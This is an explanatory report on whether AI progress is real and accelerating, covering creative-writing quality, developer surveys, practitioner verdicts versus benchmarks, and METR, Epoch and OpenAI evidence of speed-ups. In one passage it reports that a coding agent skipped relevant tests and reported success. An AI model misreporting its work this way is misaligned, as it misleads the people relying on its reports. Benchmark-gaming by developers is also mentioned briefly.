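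Stories by people who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, a score that included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Writers who were less creative, as measured by a word-association test, gained the most, and the most creative hardly gained. But stories in both AI groups were more like the others in their group. Their similarity scores were less than one point higher on a 100-point scale, though the scores of stories written without AI spanned only about eight points.

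How people use the AI also affects the writing. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote 1,000-word stories with ChatGPT 3.5. When the AI did everything and the students only approved or rejected its work, the stories were more alike than when students helped with the planning. These stories were also worse than the ones students and AI worked on together throughout.

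### Trying to train a better writer

One way to get a better signal is to train models on editors' revisions. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had revised. They assumed that the revised version was better and used 1,000 of the pairs to train reward models. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgements of writing quality, their best model matched the human verdict 74% of the time, while leading general models did little better than chance. One general model rated an AI paragraph above a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

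The researchers then used their reward model to choose among several AI revisions of a paragraph. Nine experienced writers agreed with its choices 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores were more than a point apart. That is useful for picking a draft, but a model trained for thousands of steps to score well on this reward model could learn its mistakes. Other researchers are trying to preserve variety directly. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep good but unusual answers in the training data, or reward novelty and surprise.

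OpenAI has also tried to train a model that writes better. On 11 March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a story about AI and grief by a new model that he said was good at creative writing. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has trained a fiction writing AI model* (2025) reported that he said it was the first time AI writing had really struck him, and that he didn't know how or when the company would release the model. The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing* reported that opinions of the story were divided. The prompt asked for metafiction, which suits an AI because it can write about being an AI. The company also chose the story, and one chosen story can't show how well the model usually wrote.

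OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported strong results in coding, maths and professional work, but many users thought the model wrote worse. At a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked Altman about complaints that its writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that he replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He explained that OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and promised that later versions would write better.

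Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem, so his admission is good evidence that OpenAI neglected GPT-5.2's writing. It doesn't show whether the coding training itself damaged the prose. GPT-4.5 was also an unusually big and slow model, which could explain some of the difference. Other reports of declines are anecdotes, such as a writer's remark in The Next Web's *The AI revolution is optimizing for the wrong things* that upgrades had produced worse results on some writing tasks.

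### Money, data and tired readers

Altman attributed the gap to priorities, as did Lambert in the earlier of his two essays. Lambert argued that the money in AI is not in writing and that no developer would give up coding or maths ability for slightly better prose. In the later essay, he thought writing was difficult and lacked good training data, rather than simply being ignored. He had expected non-fiction to improve much faster than it did. Companies pay for a lot of non-fiction, so commercial neglect can't easily explain why long reports and textbooks have also lagged.

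Code has more usable training data than creative writing. GitHub records the problem, the code before and after the fix, and often a test, while a published novel contains only the finished text. The Qwen team had 630 times as many coding tasks as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had edited paragraphs. But training GPT-4o on an author's finished books was enough to reverse trained writers' unfavorable judgment of its prose, and training on more of an author's text didn't help. This suggests that models can write better than they do by default, at least when someone else supplies the plot.

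Readers may also have become harder to please, as Arena's voters did. A writer for Every says AI prose seems competent at first, but repeats the same tricks so often that the reader stops taking in the meaning. The twentieth story about a lighthouse keeper is more tiresome than the first, even if it is better written, but a working program is just as useful when it looks like other programs.

Researchers could test this last explanation fairly cheaply by giving the same prompts to models from each year since 2022 and having the same readers judge all the stories blind, in mixed order. If readers consistently preferred the newer stories, rising standards would explain most of the apparent stagnation. Readers would need to see several stories from each model to notice repetition, such as main characters who are repeatedly named Elias.

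A developer could test whether creative writing has lagged because it was a low priority or because it lacks a good training signal by spending as much on fiction as on code. If low priority was the cause, new readers should like the results more and more. If the signal was the cause, the reward model's scores would keep rising after readers stopped noticing improvement. Repeating the experiment with 100,000 professionally edited paragraphs instead of 1,000 would show how much a shortage of data contributed.

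If automatic checking is what drives progress, models should have improved much more at writing code that passes tests than at writing clear, well-organised code. Both skills are worth money and GitHub has plenty of examples of both, so demand and training data probably wouldn't explain such a gap. METR's finding that models are weaker on tasks that call for judgement fits this prediction, but a proper test would have experienced programmers compare working code from models of different years without knowing which model wrote it.

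## How do practitioners judge a new model, and do they agree with the benchmarks?

Most programmers and writers judge a new model by trying it on their own work rather than waiting for a blind trial. Over several years, their verdicts broadly match the benchmarks, at least for code, where both show that models have become much more useful. From month to month, the verdicts and benchmarks often differ. Several programmers noticed little change during 2025 while scores kept rising. Some then described a sudden leap in December that doesn't stand out in the scores.

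### Trying a model out

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this informal testing "vibe-testing". In its survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people who used AI every day, 82% said they did it. The most common methods were trying a task from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Some also kept favourite test prompts, gave deliberately vague instructions, or repeated a request to see whether the answer changed. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. Most (86%) had used a model that felt very different from what they expected from its benchmark scores.

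A private prompt has an advantage over a public benchmark because its answer probably isn't in the training data. But a few prompts make a very small test, and people often choose ones that favour the new model, such as tasks that the last model failed. Corwin did this when retrying the robot game with GPT-5. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that the old model failed on a single attempt, but the old model has a 50% chance of passing each of four of them. On a second attempt it would pass about two, so a new model that was no better would seem to have improved. The programmer can avoid this by running the old model again too, preferably several times.

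A longer trial on ordinary work can reveal problems that someone trying the result for five minutes could easily miss. The developer who blogs as iximiuz used Claude Code heavily for about a month around January 2026 and added at least 50,000 lines to a website's existing code. A page for authors' profiles took two days instead of at least a week. But the agent's first version, about 2,000 lines long, had a dozen faults, including a security hole. The agent had also skipped some relevant tests and reported success.

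People also show how much they trust a model by what they stop checking. The developer voltairesviceroy (2025), in *AI from the perspective of a software developer, year-end 2025*, compares models with compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. Programmers almost never check a compiler's output, and they don't yet trust a model that much. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of the reviewers surveyed said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 10.9% trusted them more. More experienced reviewers were no more or less suspicious than others.

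Less checking doesn't always mean more trust, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users let it act without asking more often, but also interrupted it more often. Apparently they had switched from approving every step to watching for problems. The paper also cites research in which developers found unfamiliar AI code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests instead. So programmers may stop reading the code because the model is good or because there is too much code to read.

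### Two users, two winners

Even careful testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same two models. Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o on 100 short programming problems, from the point of view of four imaginary users. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, AI judges chose the answer that suited the user better.

With the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 88% of comparisons for an advanced developer but only 9% for a beginner. The researchers then rewrote each problem the way each user might ask it, for example by requesting a clear explanation, and GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose to 94%. When they reworded the problems without adding anything about the user, its share was 8%. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers unless the request called for more, which suits an expert but can leave a beginner lost.

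Human judges agreed well with the model judges on the original problems, but the check on the rewritten ones was too small to be conclusive, so the 94% figure is less reliable than the 9% figure. Still, a beginner could reasonably have preferred GPT-4o, and the benchmarks weren't wrong to rank GPT-5.1 higher.

### What developers tell surveys

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The figures below come from its *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026).

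| Year | Use AI tools | Favourable towards AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it | Answers to the trust question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | 42% | – | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% | 31% | 37,302 |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 33% | 46% | 33,244 |
| 2026 | – | 62% | different question | different question | 14,304 |

The 2023 survey had about 90,000 responses in all. Its trust figure is uncertain because Stack Overflow's *Annual Developer Survey Finds 77% of Developers Favorable of AI Tools* (2023) gives 48% in its headline rather than 42%.

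Much of developers' apparent disillusionment with AI may come from people who had never been keen on it. The table seems to show developers using AI more and liking it less, at least until 2025, but the response counts suggest that the group being asked also changed. In 2024, 45,873 people said how favourable they were, almost exactly the number who used AI or planned to. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also answered this one, including the 16% who had no plans to use AI. If none of those people were favourable, about 71% of the rest were, only slightly fewer than the year before. If none of them trusted AI either, trust among the rest would be 39% instead of 33%.

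In a 2025 survey, 66% of respondents said AI had given them answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI code took more time.

In 2026 Stack Overflow announced that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, up from 31%. That isn't a fair comparison, because the survey used to ask respondents to rate their trust on a scale from high trust to high distrust, and now asks them to choose from a list of situations. The 87% includes the 48% who trust AI when they can easily check the result and the 16% who trust it only for low-risk work. Only 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

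The tasks developers give AI are consistent with those answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, where mistakes are easier to spot. Only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

The share of respondents using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). None of these surveys used a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, blog and mailing list, and that in 2026 it changed its question about AI use. Developers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting Stack Overflow are less likely to see the survey.

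Other surveys found heavy use too. *The Hype Meets the Data* (Askayo, 2026) reports that 7,258 web developers estimated AI wrote 56% of their code, up from 28% a year earlier. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* covers more than 1,100 developers and concludes that writing code faster hasn't brought the large productivity gains many expected. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

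No one asks novelists and editors the same questions every year in a survey of similar size, and many authors have reason to hide their use of AI. Evidence of what writers think of AI models comes mostly from small studies and public complaints, such as those about GPT-5.2's prose.

### March 2025: little progress since August

Dean Valentine and three friends started ZeroPath in June 2024 to find security holes in large software projects with AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon improved their results dramatically. Nine months later, in *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, Valentine wrote that almost nothing released since that model had helped. Two later versions of Sonnet had brought small improvements, the second smaller than the first, and OpenAI's reasoning models had made no difference. Founders of other start-ups working on different problems had told Valentine much the same.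 The post spread widely, and Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, thought people took it more seriously because it came from an optimist.

The benchmarks showed rapid progress over the same months. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would have roughly tripled between August 2024 and March 2025. Valentine suspected that AI companies were partly cheating by training on the answers. A commenter replied that models had also improved on private questions written by the search company Kagi, where GPT-4.5 scored 69% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain all of the progress. But Valentine also complained that benchmarks are too much like exams, and that complaint applies to Kagi's questions too, because they are short puzzles.

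A Google DeepMind employee partly agreed, writing that the company worked hard to keep test questions out of its training data but did try to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks. The employee also wrote that most benchmarks no longer predicted usefulness well.

ZeroPath also found a weakness that exam questions don't reveal. Its customers already had more security warnings than they could handle and wanted to hear only about serious, exploitable problems. Even when instructed to report only those, models kept flagging harmless code as dangerous. Valentine thought AI companies had trained them to sound clever in conversation, which encourages them to mention anything that might be wrong. A model could get better at finding real holes without becoming more useful if it kept raising false alarms.

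The start-up's own test had limits too, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already started to saturate it. Another developer in the same field had also gained little from OpenAI's reasoning models, but admitted their team hadn't yet adapted its prompts to them.

### August to December 2025: no "oh wow"

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many ChatGPT users were disappointed, partly for reasons that had little to do with the model's ability. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu at the same time, and people who liked its warmer manner protested until the company gave it back to paying users. ChatGPT was also supposed to switch automatically between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. Altman said the automatic switching had failed for part of the first day and made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

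METR estimated that GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.8 times that of o3, released four months earlier. Someone using the basic version of GPT-5 wouldn't have seen that improvement. Months later, voltairesviceroy's manager complained about made-up answers. It turned out that the manager was using the basic version and didn't know there was a "Thinking" version.

But voltairesviceroy, who did know how to choose a model, was also unimpressed. In their view, most of 2025's gains came between January and April, with reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had no "oh wow" moments with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, and thought Claude Opus 4.5 was perhaps a small step up. Yet METR's estimated time horizon grew 2.6-fold from o3 to Opus 4.5.

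The kind of work probably explains much of this. The developer was converting a reporting tool from the 1990s into modern code, and by April models could already solve almost any self-contained problem in a few prompts, so needing four instead of five wasn't very noticeable. The remaining work involved tangled servers and code spread over several projects, and for this the developer still pasted pieces into a chat window. The developer also complained in the post that agents couldn't test or even recompile a program. Claude Code could run commands by then, so the developer may have missed the biggest improvement.

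### February 2026: "basically work since"

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, came to the opposite conclusion about the same period. On 26 February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He credited improvements in the models' quality, persistence and coherence over long tasks, though he acknowledged "a number of asterisks".

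*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, a blog post from March 2026, reports that in October 2025 Karpathy called the excitement about agents exaggerated. In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but in December agents wrote about 80% of it. The post also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a "step function improvement" since December.

The scores show no such jump. The best result on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months to February 2026, and Opus 4.5's time horizon was about on trend. METR's estimate for that model is too rough to rule out a real jump, but what Karpathy saw can be explained without one.

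### How steady progress can feel like a jump

Suppose a programmer gives a model a job with five independent one-hour steps, all of which have to go right. A model that completes each step 50% of the time finishes the whole job 3% of the time (0.5⁵), and a later model that completes each step 81% of the time finishes it 35% of the time (0.81⁵). The later model would score about 1.6 times as high on a benchmark of one-hour tasks, but it would finish 11 times as many of the programmer's jobs.

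These success rates are realistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had a horizon of about one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. On METR's curve, with the β of 0.86 from the earlier example, models with those horizons would pass 50% and 81% of one-hour tasks.

However, the steps of a real job aren't independent. An agent may notice in the fourth step that it made a mistake in the second, and go back to fix it. The same curve gives the two models a 20% and a 51% chance of completing a single five-hour task, a much smaller relative increase than from 3% to 35%.

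But even a gradual rise can cause a sudden change in what people do. Suppose the job takes five hours by hand, and it takes an hour and a half to instruct the agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the programmer does the job by hand after all. With p as the agent's chance of success, the expected time in hours is:

time = 1.5 + 5 × (1 − p)

Using the agent saves time only if p is above 30%. At 20%, the job takes five and a half hours on average, which is longer than it takes without the agent. At 51%, it takes just under four. Someone who does many jobs like this should go from handing over none of them to all of them when p passes 30%, even if p has risen gradually for a year. That change would look a lot like Karpathy's switch in December.

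Practitioners need a model to be more reliable when its failures are expensive. Willison quotes a passage about a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. A company can't run such a service without people to handle the failures, though 80% would be a good benchmark score.

Different jobs cross their thresholds at different times, so one steady trend could have produced both voltairesviceroy's verdict and Karpathy's. But this explanation can fit almost any verdict after the fact. A fairer test would have programmers record how long each job would take by hand and when they began leaving jobs of that length to agents. If thresholds are the reason, programmers should have handed over short jobs first and long ones later, rather than all in the same month.

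### Reasons to distrust a verdict

Practitioners can also be wrong, like the developers in METR's first trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Novelty is one reason, and a judgment made in launch week may change after a month of use. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that an appealing personality can make a model feel more intelligent than it is. Ruthenis was at first impressed by the summaries from Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing reports, but later decided that most of them were the usual AI slop.

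The successes other people report are also a biased sample. If 1,000 people ask an agent to build an app in a day and it works for 5% of them, 50 have an app to show off and most of the other 950 say nothing. After a month of heavy use, iximiuz felt able to dismiss about 80% of the exaggerated claims on X.

Brockman has an obvious commercial reason to praise coding agents. Valentine's interests were mixed. Valentine admitted fearing that reporting no gains would reflect badly on the team, but also wrote that slow progress was good news for someone trying to make money while models still couldn't solve the whole problem.

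A user's skill with the tools can matter a lot, and gains in skill can look like a better model. When Opus 4.5 asked for missing information instead of inventing it, voltairesviceroy wondered whether improved prompts were the cause. In another case, Claude Code spent hours failing to connect iximiuz's site to Google's storage service with a certain kind of encryption, and both it and ChatGPT said it couldn't be done. The next day iximiuz asked for a simpler version first and then for the encryption, and the same agent quickly succeeded.

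Practitioners' verdicts aren't fully independent of benchmarks, because practitioners read the benchmark charts. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) declared an inflection point in March 2026 and began the case for it with METR's time-horizon plot.

Rising expectations, by contrast, make judgments harsher, as they did with Arena's voters. In a post, voltairesviceroy called 2025 a "bumper year" by the standards of technology outside computing, "highly disappointing" compared with what AI executives had promised, and a slight to moderate disappointment by the developer's own expectations.

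## Is progress getting faster?

Progress is probably getting faster, at least in coding and maths. The clearest speed-up came in 2024 with the first reasoning models. There is also evidence of another speed-up since late 2025, but it is strongest for one company, Anthropic, and most of it isn't public.

Progress can be fast without accelerating. A time horizon that doubles every seven months gains minutes at first and hours later, but its growth rate is constant, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If progress were accelerating, the line would bend upwards.

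### One score from many benchmarks

To tell whether the pace of progress has changed, researchers need a measure that works for years, and most benchmarks don't stay useful that long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. That sounds circular, but a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. The method comes from educational testing, where students may take different exams. In its usual form, the formula is:

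expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped function from METR's time-horizon formula, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test. A later model scores 88% on that test and 12% on a harder one, and the newest model scores 50% on the harder test. If α is 0.1 for both tests, the index puts the later model 20 points above the old one and the newest another 20 points up. The oldest and newest models are then 40 points apart, even though they never took the same test, and the index predicts that the newest would score 98% on the easy one.

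Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

The index also treats ability as a single quantity. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale of difficulty can't represent benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for models, and tries four separate abilities instead. If developers mostly improve the skills that benchmarks test, a single score will make the improvement look more general than it is.

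### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that requires models to submit working code.

The researchers tried eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past results better, so they tested the curves on results they had held back. They fitted each curve to the earlier models' results, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another model and repeated this.

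On three of the four measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, made the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the test is good evidence of a speed-up but doesn't establish the growth rate. It also doesn't show what caused the speed-up, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

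WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. But the researchers had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so they could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers, so they are poor evidence about progress in fiction or everyday advice.

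The ECI has continued to rise. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 166 for both Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

A simple comparison doesn't show progress speeding up a second time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a capability score of 127, apparently on the ECI's scale. GPT-5 came out about 15 months later and scored 150, and Fable 5.2 came out about 15 months after that and scored 174. The leading models therefore gained 23 points in the first period and 24 in the second. But the first period includes the one-off jump to reasoning models, so a similar gain without such a jump could mean that the underlying pace has increased. Three models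 are too few to tell.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence for a second speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

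METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion is based on Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. The table gives the estimates as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

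| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 times would mean that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The speedup for all developers is much smaller, at 1.4 times. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

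Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR said much of it could be interpreted in more than one way. The AECI chart is the part of the evidence that METR could publish, and readers have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement about the rest.

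The evidence that progress is getting faster is weaker without the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that Claude Mythos could be a one-time jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, if only public models are counted. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks this rules out that explanation.

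dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, was less sure. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and scores within two points of them. If they are versions of the same models, as dprkay suspects, the chart has fewer independent recent results than it seems to. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and the jump may not happen again.

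### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models didn't explain the acceleration.

If that is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. AI research assistants can improve the algorithms, but they don't make chips arrive any sooner. Suppose each source used to provide half of the growth in capabilities. To double the overall growth rate while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times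 as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

If computing power stays the same, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the labour uplift needed by now is perhaps tenfold, though this is very uncertain.

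Anthropic employees informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is close to ten, but METR's first productivity trial showed how unreliable such self-reports can be. In July, Kwa estimated only that coding agents gave the company's researchers an uplift of more than two times. That is consistent with a figure of ten but far from enough to establish it. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic report or see the redacted evidence.

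### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence: the loss of its models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −average of log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI released figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out collection of the company's own code.

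*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as much in about seven weeks as it used to in a year. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a new model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

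That doesn't mean its models are becoming useful seven times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models later learn through reinforcement learning. In Lorica's example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A chart of loss would not have shown most of the improvement that reasoning models brought in 2024.

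The mismatch reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss curve bent sharply but the ECI and METR's own combined index did not. METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, for example when they reason at length. METR hypothesizes that a model with much better pretraining might gain less from that extra reasoning, so its benchmark scores would rise by less than expected from its loss.

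The bend may also reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties more than a change in AI in general. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model known as Spud, which Brockman described as two years of research coming together. On this account, the old line was unusually flat because improvements weren't reaching the models, and when they all arrived at once, they made the new line unusually steep. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

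### A lasting change or a catch-up?

Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The industry's 2024 speed-up came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't start rising faster until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.

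If AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress again after reasoning models doubled it, progress should now be about four times as fast as it was before 2024. But each company seems to have sped up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which came a year or so later than at OpenAI.

This would help explain why METR found a smaller speed-up when it included other companies' models. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic has been gaining about 29 points a year, while the industry's best score rose about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. The two indexes aren't identical, but a company that starts behind and overtakes the leader has to improve faster than the leading score. The explanation is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement that AI causes most of the current acceleration, and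 its reasons for that judgement have been redacted.

The same thing can happen with revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company does.

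Gains from scaling up reinforcement learning could also run out. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, which discusses models from 2025 such as Grok 4, argues that developers were quickly increasing the computing they used for reinforcement learning towards the amount they used for pretraining. Once the two were level, that source of extra growth would end. If time horizons normally double every seven months but double every four months for one year, they double three times that year instead of 1.7 times and end it nine months ahead of the old trend. If growth then returns to normal, they stay nine months ahead.

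There is little sign of such a return so far, since METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, down from its original estimate of seven months. But METR had changed its tasks by then, and both the choice of tasks and the uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found can affect the estimated growth rate.

Epoch AI also acknowledges that the method it developed alongside the ECI to detect accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might build up gradually. A single breakpoint also wouldn't describe the industry well if two companies' progress sped up a year apart.

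### Forecasts written down in advance

It is easy to find a trend that fits the past, so earlier forecasts are a useful check. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly taking over AI research. It forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score in August was about 75%. That month Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, judged that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

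The SWE-bench miss is evidence against the very fast progress in the scenario, but the target was poor. OpenAI's reviewers later found serious faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved only the other 418 would have scored 83.6%, just below the forecast. When scores are near the top of a benchmark, a missed forecast can reflect the quality of the test as much as the ability of the models.

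Greenblatt's later expectations erred in the other direction, if METR is right. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two. The top of Greenblatt's range is about the lowest figure that METR said wouldn't surprise it. Mowshowitz also calculates that the Anthropic result puts AI's effect on research several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That made the scenario look too slow in November 2026, although it had looked too fast on a different measure in August 2025. A company can also speed up its research for months before the public sees a better model, so forecasts based on public models may lag behind.

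The clearest forecasting miss was on time horizons. On 14 January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Explaining the mistake in March, Cotra described starting from the long-run trend since 2019, which implied a little under 20 hours, and then raising the figure because growth might have sped up.

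Cotra's adjustment was too small. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days gives about 22 hours at the end of 2026. The 131-day doubling time for models since 2023 gives about 45 hours, and the 89-day doubling time for models since 2024 gives about 120 hours. Cotra's forecast could therefore be much too low without any new acceleration in 2026, because the faster trend had already begun. The forecast's error is better evidence for that earlier speed-up than for a second one.

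By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. The old task set can't test that guess, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours from that set unreliable.

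## Do benchmark gains show up in real work?

Benchmark gains show up in real work, but agents are much less reliable there than their scores suggest. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished, without help, nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, twice the share in March. But one estimate based on benchmarks suggested that the best model could already finish 27-hour tasks four times out of five. Some of that gap is real, and some exists because the two figures measure different things.

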